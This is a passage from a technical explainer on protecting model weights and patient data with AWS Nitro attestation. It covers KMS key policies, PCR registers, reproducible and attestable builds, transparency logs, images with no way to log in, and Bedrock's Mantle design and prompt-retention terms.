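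This mistake is easy to overlook. In an example policy from Trail of Bits, the first statement admits any role to which the account has granted access to the key, although the policy appears to admit only the account's root user and one attested enclave. Ruiz and Vílchez López write in *Your LLM Runs in a Nitro Enclave. Who's Checking the Enclave?* that many organisations add attestation conditions but forget to remove an older administrator statement. The article gives no count and promotes a scanner that looks for this error.

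AWS suggests changing the default statement so that it allows every action except `Decrypt`. The changed statement still allows `ReEncrypt`, which decrypts data inside KMS and encrypts it again under another key. Trail of Bits notes that `ReEncrypt` doesn't support attestation. An administrator with the remaining permissions could therefore re-encrypt the data key under a KMS key they control, then decrypt it.

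A safer policy lists only the few actions that administrators need and omits `ReEncrypt`. It can also include an explicit denial, which overrides any permission granted elsewhere. For enclaves, Containment Chamber's *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal* explicitly denies decryption and key generation to any request without attestation. A policy protecting the model's weights should also deny `ReEncrypt` to such requests.

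### Exact images and signed images

Suppose the March image contains a flaw that lets a user of the model read the server's memory, and the April image fixes it. The developer has to accept the new image and reject the old one.

When the policy checks PCR4 and PCR12, the developer calculates April's PCR4 value and adds it to the policy alongside March's. KMS then accepts either value while the hospital starts April instances and stops the March ones. Once the developer removes March's value, no instance that starts from the March image can obtain the key. The hospital still needs to stop the old instances, because any that already have the data key can keep using it.

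With PCR7 in the policy, the developer signs the April image with the same certificate and doesn't change the policy. But the March image still passes too, as AWS cautions, because it has the same Secure Boot policy and a valid signature. A hospital administrator who can launch instances could start the March image again, let it collect the key and use the known flaw to copy the weights. The attestation document would be genuine throughout this rollback attack.

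To stop it, the developer must create a new certificate, sign the April image with it and install it as the only certificate the image's firmware accepts. This gives a new PCR7 value, which replaces the old one in the policy. The change blocks every image signed with the old certificate, including sound ones, so the developer must re-sign and rebuild any it still needs. If it does this after each security fix, PCR7 saves little work compared with PCR4.

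Relying on PCR7 also makes the private signing key as sensitive as the weights. Anyone who has the key can sign an image that allows logins, and KMS will release the data key to that image. The developer cannot avoid this risk by making new keys for each build, because PCR7 would change each time. GitLink's *NitroTPM Attestation Samples*, a mirror of Amazon's sample code, includes a database image that reuses a stored signing identity. The sample code signs the image after the build, so that the private key never enters the build system's file store.

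Pinning the exact image is the better default for weights whose loss would do serious harm, because the developer can block a flawed version with one edit. PCR7 makes more sense for a system with frequent updates and a well-guarded signing key, provided the developer is ready to replace the certificate when an old image becomes dangerous.

### Who can rewrite the policy

A key policy that specifies an exact image must be edited at every update, so someone must have permission to replace it. That person can also enter the PCR4 value of an image that allows logins, start an instance from it and collect the data key. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because KMS would apply the new policy correctly. A policy based on PCR7 reduces the number of people who need this permission, but gives similar power to whoever holds the signing key.

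The danger depends on whose secret the key protects. The key to the weights belongs to the developer's account, so the hospital's administrators cannot edit the key's policy. The remaining risk comes from the developer's own staff or anyone who steals their credentials.

The hospital is less protected if the developer's account also holds a key to the patient notes. Trail of Bits points out that an insider can then decrypt the data directly through KMS, leaving the attested code unchanged so that every check still passes. The hospital can avoid this by keeping the key in its own account. It can also verify the attestation document on its own and encrypt the notes to the instance's public key, which requires no key policy.

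A service with thousands of customers may not be able to give each of them control of a key. Trail of Bits describes a way to make the key's policy checkable. The developer builds a hash of the policy into the image, and the attested program fetches the current policy and checks it against the hash before using the key. An administrator could still change the policy just after the check, so the policy must also deny everyone permission to change it.

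KMS normally rejects a policy like this because, according to AWS, a safety check requires that whoever creates a key can also change its policy later. Trail of Bits notes that a command-line option skips the check. Once the policy is frozen, a developer who finds a flaw in the pinned image cannot remove that image from the policy, and has to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and retire the old one.

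Even a frozen policy can be changed, because AWS tells customers locked out of a key to contact support to regain access. Trail of Bits doesn't know how Amazon authenticates these requests, and thinks support staff are unlikely to check whether an attested system depends on the key. It also knows of no public log of changes to key policies. CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity, includes the PCR values from attested requests. The key's owner can use it to notice a release to an unfamiliar image, but only afterwards, and the hospital would depend on the owner to share the log.

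### Nitro Enclaves compared with whole instances

Amazon offered attestation for part of an instance long before it offered it for a whole instance. SiliconANGLE's *AWS announces general availability of secure computing EC2 Nitro Enclaves* (2020) reported that Nitro Enclaves became generally available on 28 October 2020. An enclave is a small virtual machine that takes processor cores and memory from a parent instance. The parent's administrators cannot log in to the enclave or read its memory.

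This isolation limits what an enclave can do. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no persistent storage and no external network, only a local socket to its parent instance. The parent has to relay any traffic between the enclave and KMS or storage. An enclave also cannot use a GPU, even when its parent has one. AWS has published a design that runs a language model in an enclave, but on an instance without GPUs.

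These limits suit a small program that signs payments or decrypts card numbers, but they suit a large model poorly. In another of Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* transcripts, Amazon product manager William Yap explained that adding networking, storage and GPUs to enclaves would have made them increasingly like ordinary instances, so Amazon brought attestation to ordinary instances instead. These keep their usual network connections, disks and GPUs.

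With instance attestation, however, the customer has to build the isolation that an enclave has by default. An instance also runs a full operating system alongside the model, so the hospital has much more code to examine in the approved image. An enclave is better for a small task that needs only a processor and memory, but a model that needs a GPU requires instance attestation.

The two kinds of attestation document have almost the same format and lead to the same Amazon root certificate, but the register numbers have different meanings. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives the meanings for enclaves:

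| Register | In an enclave's document | In an instance's document |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole enclave image | Constant value |
| PCR1 | Kernel and first-stage file system | Constant value |
| PCR2 | The application | Add-on firmware code |
| PCR3 | The parent instance's role | Add-on firmware data |
| PCR4 | The parent instance's ID | Boot programs, here the UKI |
| PCR7 | Not among the standard measurements | Secure Boot policy |
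| PCR8 | Certificate that signed the enclave image | Left to the operating system |
| PCR12 | Not among the standard measurements | Boot parameters from outside the UKI |

A verifier can identify an enclave's software by checking PCR0. On an instance, the same check would accept any image, because PCR0 holds the same constant on every instance. PCR4 is the most important register on an instance, but on an enclave it only shows which parent instance the enclave runs on.

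An all-zero PCR12 on an instance means that nobody added boot parameters, but an all-zero PCR0 in an enclave means that the enclave is running in debug mode, which exposes its memory to the parent. A key policy that still accepts an all-zero PCR0 after testing would release the key to any debug enclave that meets its other conditions.

A key policy for an enclave can likewise require either an exact image, through PCR0, or any image signed with a given certificate, through PCR8. It can also restrict the key to a particular role through PCR3 or a particular parent instance through PCR4. An instance's attestation document has no register for either, so the policy for the model's weights restricts the role through its `Principal` line.

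KMS distinguishes the two sets of values by condition key, using `kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR4` for enclaves and `kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4` for instances. A hospital that writes its own verifier has to check the field name itself. According to AWS's *Verifying the root of trust*, an enclave's document lists its registers under `pcrs`, and an instance's document lists them under `nitrotpm_pcrs`.

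## How can an outsider connect a hash to source code?

A matching PCR4 value shows that an instance booted the image the developer published, but not that the image was built from the published source code. A dishonest developer could release a clean program for review, add a few lines that copy patient notes, build the image from the altered version and publish that image's measurements. The hospital's checks would all pass. The hospital could examine the image directly, but compiled programs are much harder to read than source code.

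An attacker can cause the same mismatch without the developer's knowledge. In *Attestable Builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) recount how attackers broke into a build server at SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, in 2020 and added code to the company's updates. The source repository didn't change, so nobody reviewing it could have noticed. By the time investigators found the added code on the build machines, many companies and government bodies had received the updates.

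### From source code to a running machine

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, describe three links that an outsider needs:

1. Source review: someone reads the source code and decides that it does what the developer claims.
2. Reproducible build: the reviewer builds the software from that source and gets the published reference measurement.
3. Attestation: a running machine reports the same measurement in signed evidence.

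A reproducible build produces bit-for-bit identical output whenever anyone repeats it from the same inputs. The match has to be exact because nobody can tell from a mismatched hash whether the difference is a harmless date or a backdoor. For an attestable AMI, every block of the root file system must be identical in every build.

Wilde and colleagues suggest that a few skilled reviewers could check the source, rebuild the software and publish the measurements they get, so that not every hospital has to do this work. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that reproducible builds improve security only if independent builders keep comparing their results with what the developer distributes.

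### Why two builds differ

Dates are a common reason that two builds of the same source code have different hashes. A compiler can write the current date into a program, and archive tools record when each file last changed. The usual remedy is an environment variable called `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, which gives build tools a fixed time to use instead of the clock. The Linux kernel also records the names of the user and computer that built it. *Reproducible builds*, a page in the kernel documentation, tells builders to override both names with fixed values.

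Programs can also contain the path of the directory they were built in. When Wilde and colleagues compiled version 5.0.6 of CCF, Microsoft's framework for confidential applications, their measurement didn't match the official one. Microsoft's developers told them that the official build used the directory `/_w/CCF`, and with that path the measurement matched. Builders can avoid this problem by agreeing on a directory or by using the compiler option `-ffile-prefix-map`, which replaces the real path with a fixed one. According to AWS's *Establishing verifiable security*, Go has kept paths and dates out of its output since version 1.21.

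The order in which files are processed can also change the build's output. A build script may process a directory's files in the order the file system lists them, which varies between computers. Sorting the list first solves this. Wilde and colleagues found that Mystikos, a system for running Linux programs in a TEE, compiled to a different binary on the ext4 file system than on XFS or Btrfs.

Disk images can also differ between builds even when the files in them are identical. Reproducible Builds' *System images* explains that if a builder creates an ext4 file system, mounts it and copies files into it, the placement of the records that describe those files can vary. A tool that writes the whole file system in one pass avoids this. The build recipe also has to fix the dm-verity salt, because picking a random salt for each build gives identical files a different root hash.

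Unpinned packages cause larger differences. A command such as `apt-get install cmake` may fetch one version in March and another in April. AWS's guide therefore pins the base image by its hash and names an exact version of each package it installs. The dependencies of those packages need to be pinned too. Setting `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` to a date in March won't automatically make `apt-get` install packages from that date, as Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* notes. The builder has to point `apt-get` at an archive of the repository from that date.

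Even a careful rebuilder can fail if the developer's instructions are incomplete. The documentation for Gramine, a tool for running ordinary programs in a TEE, lists Ubuntu 22.04 as a platform for version 1.8. Wilde and colleagues built that version on Ubuntu 22.04 and got measurements that didn't match the release. They succeeded only after the developers supplied details of the release environment, which used Debian 11 with particular packages, compiler options and environment variables.

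Keys and certificates are harder to handle because they are supposed to be unpredictable. TEE versions of the database MongoDB and the web server Nginx create a new certificate during each build and include it in the measured software, so no two builds match. The solution is to leave the certificate out of the image and supply it after the machine passes attestation.

Signatures inside an image also make it hard to reproduce. Hugenroth and colleagues give the example of smartphone firmware that contains a signed bootloader. Common signature algorithms use a fresh random number each time, and making that number predictable can expose the private key. The signing key may also be locked inside separate hardware. Signing as late as possible, as Amazon's Nix samples do, lets an outsider repeat all the earlier steps without the key.

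### Amazon's two ways to build an image

Amazon offers two ways to build an attestable AMI. One uses Nix, a build system that describes each step by its exact inputs. Amazon describes the images from this builder as "bit-by-bit reproducible" in its sample repository, mirrored by GitLink. The other uses the KIWI NG recipe for Amazon Linux 2023.

Nix is well suited to this, since a lock file identifies the source code, compiler and other dependencies by their hashes. But *Kettle* distinguishes a reproducible build environment from a reproducible output. Even if Nix gives two people the same compiler and source, the compiler may still write a random value into the program. Amazon's description is therefore a claim about the whole builder, including the tools that assemble the disk. Two people can easily test that claim for a particular image by building the same version on separate computers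 and comparing PCR4.

Nix normally downloads ready-made packages from a public cache when it can, so two people who use the same cache could get the same image without compiling most of it. Their matching hashes connect the whole image to source code only if at least one of them turned off the cache and compiled everything.

A NixOS maintainer explains in the forum thread *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* that the finished image is immutable and has no Nix tools, so customers can't reconfigure a running machine the way NixOS users normally do. They build a new image instead, and reviewers have to repeat that build.

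The KIWI NG recipe fixes fewer of the build's inputs. AWS's tutorial tells the builder to start from the latest Amazon Linux 2023 image and install KIWI NG and other tools without specifying versions. The recipe then installs packages from a mirror of Amazon's repository. If the developer follows these steps in March and the hospital follows them in June, they may get different tool versions and different packages.

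Amazon Linux can reduce the difference. According to AWS's *Deterministic upgrades through versioned repositories on AL2023*, it locks each instance by default to the repository version that Amazon used for its image, and earlier versions remain available. The developer could record the March version, and the hospital could start from the same Amazon image and set the recipe to use the same packages. They would still have to agree on timestamps, file-system identifiers and the dm-verity salt.

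AWS's instructions for the recipe include no promise that two builds will match, and they don't fix enough of the inputs to guarantee it. Whether a fully pinned version would repeat bit for bit is an open question, which the same comparison of PCR4 values could settle. Until someone shows that it would, a developer who wants outsiders to rebuild the image has good reason to choose Nix, although AWS's guide to attestable AMIs presents KIWI NG as the required tool.

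A hospital that receives a KIWI NG image can mount the disk image, compare the system files with the packages Amazon distributes, and concentrate on the files the developer added. It still has to trust Amazon's packages, but it no longer has to trace gigabytes of files to the developer.

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) reports that Amazon's standard tool for building Nitro Enclave images generally does not produce reproducible ones, and uses Nix with another image builder instead. AWS's guide shows that the standard tool can be part of a repeatable process if the person building the image pins the tool's version and all of its inputs. The guide's example compiles a cryptographic library and lists the resulting PCR values, so readers can check their own results against Amazon's.

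### An attempt to rebuild 115 deployments

Wilde and colleagues studied how often this works in practice, using 115 TEE applications from a public GitHub list and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. Of these, 95 used SGX, an Intel technology that usually isolates one program rather than a whole virtual machine. Another 15 used AMD SEV-SNP, three used Intel TDX, and two didn't specify a technology. The sample did not cover Amazon's Nitro System, so the results don't give a success rate for attestable AMIs.

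Most projects failed before the researchers could try a build:

| What the project published | Projects |
|---|---|
| Neither source code nor a reference value | 22 |
| Source code only | 59 |
| A reference value only | 7 |
| Both | 27 |

The researchers also counted a finished program as a reference value if they could calculate the measurement from it. The 88 projects that did not publish both source code and a reference value make up 77 per cent of the sample, which the paper's abstract rounds up to 80 per cent. Far more projects published source code than published a reference value.

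The researchers then tried to rebuild the other 27. They reproduced seven using only public information and three more with help from the developers. Two of the remaining 17 wouldn't compile because software they needed was no longer available. Outsiders could therefore confirm the measurements of 10 of the 115 projects, or about 9 per cent.

Developers explained six of the 17 failures, but the other 11 teams didn't reply. In one of those 11 cases, a payment network called MobileCoin, the researchers ruled out timestamps, build paths, the file system and compiler randomness, but still couldn't explain the difference. After a failed rebuild, the hospital can't tell whether the program was tampered with. If the developer publishes the finished program as well as its hash, a tool such as diffoscope can at least show which parts differ.

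The developers of Secret Network, a platform for private blockchain contracts, sign its SGX version with an undisclosed key, so outsiders can't reproduce that version even though its source is public. The researchers did reproduce the newer SEV-SNP version. On TDX, only two of the five reported measurements matched.

The choice of build system made a clear difference among the 84 non-academic projects. None of the 31 academic ones was reproducible.

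| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile, a script for building a Docker image | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| Unspecified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

A difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.012), but it doesn't prove that switching to Nix would raise a project's chances from 5 to 43 per cent. The top group has only seven projects, and teams that choose such tools may already care more about reproducibility. The totals also include projects that published too little for anyone to attempt a comparison, which by the paper's counts include at least 37 of the 57 with unspecified build systems. The researchers found no statistically significant link between success and the type of TEE.

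The researchers interviewed 12 developers of SGX software to find out why so few projects were reproducible. Only one called reproducibility a priority, while eight gave it little or no priority. Seven understood "reproducible" to mean that others could repeat published results, as in science, and only three described it as building the same binary from the same source. Six complained that they had limited control over the build environment, which in larger organisations may belong to another team.

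Making a build reproducible seems manageable. One interviewee's organisation assigned an employee to it for about five to six weeks. Another interviewee estimated that it took perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of development effort over the years, including some months spent on nothing else. This developer, whose company advertises reproducibility, said that customers often lose interest once they learn what checking involves. The sample was small and half of the participants worked in academia, so these figures don't represent the industry as a whole. Judging by these interviews, though, a hospital could get more from developers by making a repeatable build a condition of purchase.

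Publishing source code for every release carries a security risk, however. One interviewee pointed out that the source of an urgent fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before users have installed the update. If the developer delays publication, the hospital has to choose between running software with a known flaw and accepting an image that no outsider has rebuilt.

### Builds that come with a signature

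An attestable build runs inside a TEE, which signs a statement linking the source code to the finished software. The hospital can check the signature instead of repeating the build. This helps when a build is hard to make deterministic. Hugenroth and colleagues note that Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image, and that 2 per cent of the packages in its 2023 release still weren't reproducible.

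Their prototype uses a Nitro Enclave and works as follows:

1. The build service starts a new enclave from a public image with known measurements.
2. A small supervising program in the enclave starts a sandbox, a restricted area for the build.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and gives their hash to the supervisor.
4. The build runs inside the sandbox and reports the hash of the finished software.
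5. The supervisor requests an attestation document containing the enclave's measurements and both hashes.

The sandbox is necessary because build instructions can run arbitrary code. Without it, a malicious script could replace the recorded source hash with that of a clean project. The supervisor accepts the source hash only once, before any build instructions run. The script can still produce malicious software, but reviewers can find the script because the recorded hash covers it.

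The prototype built the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five non-reproducible Debian packages without changes to their source code. Starting the enclave added about 42 seconds. Building all the test projects took 1 hour 34 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary sandboxed server. A stricter sandbox raised the time to 2 hours 14 minutes.

The hospital now has to trust the TEE, the supervisor and the sandbox. If the TEE is a Nitro Enclave, the hospital relies on Amazon's signature, as it already does for the NitroTPM document, so the method doesn't add another company to trust. But a flaw in the TEE could now undermine the evidence about how the software was made as well as where it runs. If someone discovers such a flaw, the developer has to rebuild the affected software on corrected hardware or firmware.

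Someone must also vouch for the build image. AWS (2024) describes TEE Compile, an earlier tool from Automata Network that builds Rust and Go programs in a Nitro Enclave and outputs signed hashes of the source and the build output. *Kettle* objects that the tool's design doesn't specify how an outsider gets a trustworthy reference measurement for the enclave. *Kettle*'s system makes the build environment reproducible, so outsiders can rebuild that one environment and then accept its signed results for many other projects. It also relies on signatures that trace back to AMD or Intel instead of Amazon.

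Fireblocks, a digital-asset security company, uses a private version of the same idea. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* explains that Fireblocks used a guarded computer with no network connection to create an enclave for building other enclaves. The build enclave accepts a version of the source only if several maintainers have signed it. A separate store releases the signing key only after checking the build enclave's measurements. An intruder who controls the company's ordinary build servers therefore can't sign altered software. An outside customer gets less assurance unless Fireblocks also lets the customer check the source and the guarded first build.

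Attestable builds can also cover source code that the developer wants to keep secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a builder that hashes the source S and the build configuration C, builds the software, and records its measurement m. The TEE then signs a hash of this record:

d = (H(S), H(C), m)

The hospital receives d and the signed report, but not the source. It can't tell from H(S) alone what the program does. H(S) becomes useful if an auditor has reviewed the source in private and confirms that it has the same hash. The paper requires the builder itself to be public, either as reproducible open-source code or as binaries.

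Hugenroth and colleagues suggest combining reproducible and attestable builds by running the same reproducible build in TEEs from several manufacturers. If the outputs match, the hospital needs only one of the manufacturers to be trustworthy and doesn't have to decide which.

Researchers are also exploring proofs that don't require rebuilding the software or trusting hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that a particular compiler turned a given source program into a given binary. Producing such proofs takes far more computation than ordinary compilation, so they are poorly suited to a whole disk image today.

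### Public logs of approved software

A developer could still give different hospitals different reference measurements. It might publish a version that reviewers approve, then send one hospital the measurements of a version that copies the hospital's notes. That hospital's check would pass, and the reviewers would never see the software it was using.

A transparency log makes a special version harder to hide. It is a public list to which the operator can only add entries, and each entry can record the measurement of a release. The hospital's software refuses any machine whose measurement isn't in the log, so the operator has to list the special version where reviewers can see it.

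The log uses a tree of hashes, much as dm-verity does. Suppose it has four entries with hashes a, b, c and d. In simplified form, the operator signs this root:

R4 = H(H(a || b) || H(c || d))

To prove that c is in the log, the operator gives the hospital d and H(a || b). The hospital calculates H(c || d), appends it to H(a || b), hashes the result, and checks that this final hash equals R4. For a log with a million entries, this proof needs only about 20 hashes.

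When the operator adds four more entries, e to h, the new root is:

R8 = H(R4 || H(H(e || f) || H(g || h)))

Anyone who kept R4 can ask for the hash of the new half, hash the two together, and check that the result is R8. If the operator had changed or deleted an old entry, this check would fail. The operator could still show one hospital a separate log, so independent witnesses need to compare and sign the roots they see.

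Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, uses a log in this way. The service processes AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or computer. Apple records the measurements of every production release in a public, append-only log. A user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log, so users don't have to check anything themselves.

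Apple also promised to publish the software image of each release within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if a relevant update became available. Researchers can inspect these images, but Apple promised source code for only some of the most security-critical components. The log is therefore stronger evidence of which public binary a server runs than of which source code produced that binary. Apple also writes the software on the user's device that performs the check, so users depend on Apple to enforce its own rule.

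A malicious release can be logged as easily as a safe one, so the log's value depends on people examining the entries. Hugenroth and colleagues also use the log to publish revocation notices, so that a hospital learns when a release or the TEE that built it is no longer safe. A company can instead run a private notary, a service that stores a measurement after enough authorised people approve it. AWS describes one for enclaves that need to recognise one another. A notary can keep the company's own systems consistent, but an outsider can't check whether it gives everyone the same answer.

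### Problems that every rebuild would repeat

Rebuilding a program from the same source keeps any flaws in that source. If the model server's code has a bug that exposes patient notes, everyone who builds it gets the same vulnerable program, and its measurement matches on every machine.

Someone can also plant a flaw in the files that everyone treats as the source. In 2024, developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression tools included in many Linux systems. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that the attacker had put a malicious file in the release archive but not in the source repository. Anyone who rebuilt the software from that archive would have started with the same malicious file. Building from the repository would have left that file out, but it wouldn't protect against an attacker who put all the malicious code in the repository.

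A compromised compiler is harder to find, because it can add a backdoor to a program whose source is clean. Ken Thompson made the problem famous in a 1984 lecture. His compiler detects when it is compiling a target program, such as the one that checks passwords, and adds the backdoor. It also detects when it is compiling its own source code, and copies its malicious code into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete the malicious lines from the compiler's source, and the backdoor will survive each time someone recompiles the compiler with itself. Independent builders who all start with this compiler will produce the same backdoored program and agree on its hash.

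David Wheeler proposed a test called diverse double-compiling. A reviewer compiles the suspect compiler's source with a different, trusted compiler. The resulting program should behave like the suspect compiler, although its bytes will differ. The reviewer then uses it to compile the same source again. If the compiler's output is deterministic and the suspect compiler came from that source, the second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A mismatch means that something else went into the suspect compiler.

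The test works only if the trusted compiler doesn't contain the same backdoor. The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to reduce this risk by starting from very small programs and using them to build progressively larger tools. That leaves far less prebuilt code to inspect than a modern compiler contains, but someone still has to inspect it and trust the computer that runs the first program.

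## What changes when nobody can log in?

An outsider who can connect an image to its source code can also check what the image leaves out. The developer in the hospital example could promise that its engineers will never log in to the machine that processes patient notes, and back the promise with permissions and an audit log. Both are outside the machine, so an administrator could grant an engineer access, let the engineer copy the notes, and then withdraw the access without changing any of the three registers the hospital checks. The log might record this, but the developer owns the log, and the hospital would learn of the theft only afterwards.

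If the image contains no way to log in, the hospital can verify this itself. The root hash covers every file in the root file system, so adding a login service changes the root hash, the UKI and the PCR4 value. When AWS launched instance attestation, it noted that customers could already shut out their own administrators but could not verify that a particular instance was set up this way.

### What Amazon's sample image removes

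Amazon's sample image for Amazon Linux 2023 removes or disables seven things that AWS classes as remote access mechanisms:

| Removed or disabled | What it would let an operator do |
|---|---|
| SSH server | Log in over the network, run commands and copy files |
| cloud-init | Supply a script, known as user data, for the machine to run at boot |
| Systems Manager agent | Open a session through AWS's management service, without SSH |
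| EC2 Instance Connect | Log in by SSH with a temporary key that AWS delivers |
| Serial console | Log in through a text terminal that works even when the network is down |
| Command port of chrony, the time service | Send commands to the program that sets the clock |
| Message-of-the-day package | Change the greeting shown at login, or the scripts that produce it |

Removing cloud-init matters most for attestation. User data is part of the instance's settings, not its disk image, so PCR4 is the same whatever the user data contains. If the approved image ran user data, the developer could launch it with a script that creates an account and installs an SSH server, and the hospital's check would still pass.

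The Systems Manager agent is easy to overlook because it connects outwards to AWS, so a firewall that blocks all incoming connections doesn't stop it. EC2 Instance Connect needs an SSH server, so removing Instance Connect is an extra precaution in case someone later puts the server back.

The last two items in the table are less obvious dangers. If the clock is wrong, a program may accept an expired certificate. The message-of-the-day package contains scripts that run as programs, so an operator who could edit them could change what the machine does.

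The recipe excludes six of the seven by telling KIWI NG to ignore the packages that supply them. It disables the serial console with a boot parameter inside the UKI, which PCR4 covers. An operator who tried to turn the console back on by passing a parameter from outside the UKI would change PCR12.

Customers can reverse any of these choices. AWS explains how to add packages and first-boot scripts to the image recipe. Adding the SSH server back changes PCR4, so a hospital that still expects the old value will reject the machine, but one that accepts each new value from the developer without a review will not notice the server. Reviewers also need to read the first-boot scripts closely, because a script could download and run a program. PCR4 would cover the script but not the downloaded program.

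### Login-free systems that still let people in

Some systems without an SSH server provide another way to get a shell, the program in which an administrator types commands, so the absence of an SSH server from an image doesn't prove that nobody can log in. Bottlerocket, Amazon's Linux system for running containers (packaged programs that share one kernel), has neither an SSH server nor a shell. But as Bottlerocket's *Shell-less Host* explains, an operator can start a special container that has a shell and access to the underlying machine.

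Talos Linux, made by Sidero Labs for the container manager Kubernetes, has a similar route. Sidero Labs' *How to SSH into Talos Linux* gives a single command that starts a temporary container that can see the host's processes and network, and the host's files appear in a folder inside it. Both routes are useful for ordinary administration, but on the hospital's machine they would let the developer's engineers run code that no reviewer has seen.

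A reviewer therefore has to look for anything that accepts new code from outside, including container managers and automatic updaters. The developer can remove such programs or restrict them to containers whose hashes are fixed in the image.

### What can still get in and out

The hospital still needs some way to reach the machine in order to use it. In the talk that Kazuya transcribed, the Amazon engineer Alex Graf said the aim is to define the interface to the outside world so narrowly that sensitive data cannot leak through it. AWS advises customers to allow only API calls that are authenticated, authorised and logged, to run a firewall inside the instance, and to make all storage read-only. Six channels still need attention after these measures are in place.

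An engineer who can't log in may still have a way in through the application's own interface. The hospital needs to send notes and receive summaries, but model servers often accept other requests too, such as loading a different model, changing settings or showing recent activity. The image should leave out these functions or restrict them to callers it can identify, and the reviewer should treat each remaining function as a possible way in.

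The approved program may need outbound network access to reach KMS and a storage service, and an intruder could use the same connection to send data elsewhere. A firewall in the cloud account can limit this, but the developer's administrators can change its rules without affecting PCR4. A firewall inside the image is part of the measured system and can block connections to all but a few addresses. Even an allowed address may be unsafe, because the same storage service may also hold an attacker's files. The program should encrypt whatever it sends with keys that only the intended recipient has.

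**Logs and crash reports.** A program that fails on a badly formatted note might copy the note into its error message. A crash report may include a copy of the program's memory, with notes and model weights in it. EC2 lets an account's operators send an instance a diagnostic interrupt, which can make a suitably configured Linux system crash and save its memory. The image's builders can turn off memory dumps and restrict logs to a fixed set of fields, such as the time, an error code and the length of the request.

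**Instance metadata.** Each instance can query a local service for its settings, its temporary AWS credentials and its user data. Removing cloud-init stops the machine from running user data as a script, but another program could still read it. If the developer's program gets its log server's address from user data, an administrator could change the address and redirect the logs. The program should treat everything from this service as untrusted input, and the builder should put security settings inside the image.

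An administrator can copy a machine's disks or attach new ones through the cloud provider's management interface. Copying the root disk reveals only the approved software. Any disk that holds notes needs encryption, with a key that KMS releases only to the approved image. The image should also ignore unfamiliar disks, since a program that loads settings or plug-ins from one would be running unmeasured code. Encryption doesn't stop an administrator from replacing a data disk with an older copy, so a program that depends on current records has to check for that.

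The developer can replace the whole machine by stopping the approved instance and giving its network address to one that allows logins. Nothing in the original image can prevent this, so the hospital's software has to require a new attestation document whenever it connects and, as with relay attacks, encrypt the notes to the key in that document. The replacement then fails the check and receives no notes. Attestation keeps the notes secret, but the developer can still shut the service down.

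### Mantle, Amazon's own service without logins

Amazon uses the same method in Bedrock, its API service for AI models from several developers. In December 2025 it described Mantle, the system that runs the models. According to AWS, Mantle's "zero operator access" design leaves Amazon's operators no technical means of reaching customer data. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that all of Bedrock's models run on Mantle.

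AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, by the project's lead engineer, Anthony Liguori, contrasts Mantle's design with Amazon's usual practice. Elsewhere, Amazon gives operators only the access they need for a task, for a limited time, and logs and audits how they use it. Mantle has no SSH, Systems Manager sessions or serial consoles, and operators manage it through automation and restricted APIs instead. Amazon must sign each update to the inference software, and Mantle verifies each signature before accepting the update. The services that handle model weights and customers' prompts also produce signed NitroTPM measurements.

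Liguori's post doesn't explain who checks those measurements or what happens if one is wrong, and it includes no reference measurements or source code. The signature on an update shows customers that Amazon approved the software, but not what the software does.

Customers also have no documented way to request the evidence. In July 2026, AWS listed 36 API actions for Mantle, covering tasks such as sending prompts, managing files, fine-tuning models and changing data retention settings. None returns an attestation document. A hospital that uses Bedrock therefore has to accept Amazon's account of Mantle. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, by contrast, gives users' devices measurements to check before they send anything.

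The measurements may still help Amazon enforce its own rules. For example, if Amazon releases model weights only to approved images, a rogue employee can't load them on a machine that allows logins. This protects customers from individual employees, but customers still depend on Amazon to run the check. A hospital that needs to see the evidence would have to use a model on an EC2 instance that the hospital or the model's developer has set up for attestation. That is possible only if the developer agrees to supply the weights.

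### Prompts that Bedrock keeps

Removing logins from Mantle doesn't stop Bedrock from saving prompts elsewhere. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that Bedrock's checks for misuse were fully automated, with no human review of prompts or outputs, and that Bedrock stored neither. This changed in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. To use the model through Bedrock, customers had to choose a setting that, according to AWS, let AWS keep their data for 30 days and share it with Anthropic, which also required human review.

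Securosis, a security research firm, objected that one API call could change the setting for a whole account before the customer's security team had heard of it. The firm recommended a policy to block the call. That policy is a sensible safeguard, but it is another rule in the customer's account that someone with enough authority can change.

According to AWS's *Data retention* as of November 2026, Amazon no longer shares prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with Anthropic, but keeps them for up to 30 days and may review them itself. Customers must still opt in before using these models. Other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, work without any retention.

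The November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes zero operator access "subject to" these exceptions. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, it says that automated checks run on all stored traffic and that humans may review whatever a classifier flags. The *Data retention* page allows review of any request to a model with this requirement, so a hospital should plan for that broader access.

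AWS (2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme built with Anthropic that will let eligible customers use these models while keeping the data in a cloud environment they control. Under the November terms, those customers have zero retention until 31 December 2026. After that, Amazon will keep their traffic for up to 30 days too, although it plans to let them use their own storage and encryption keys.

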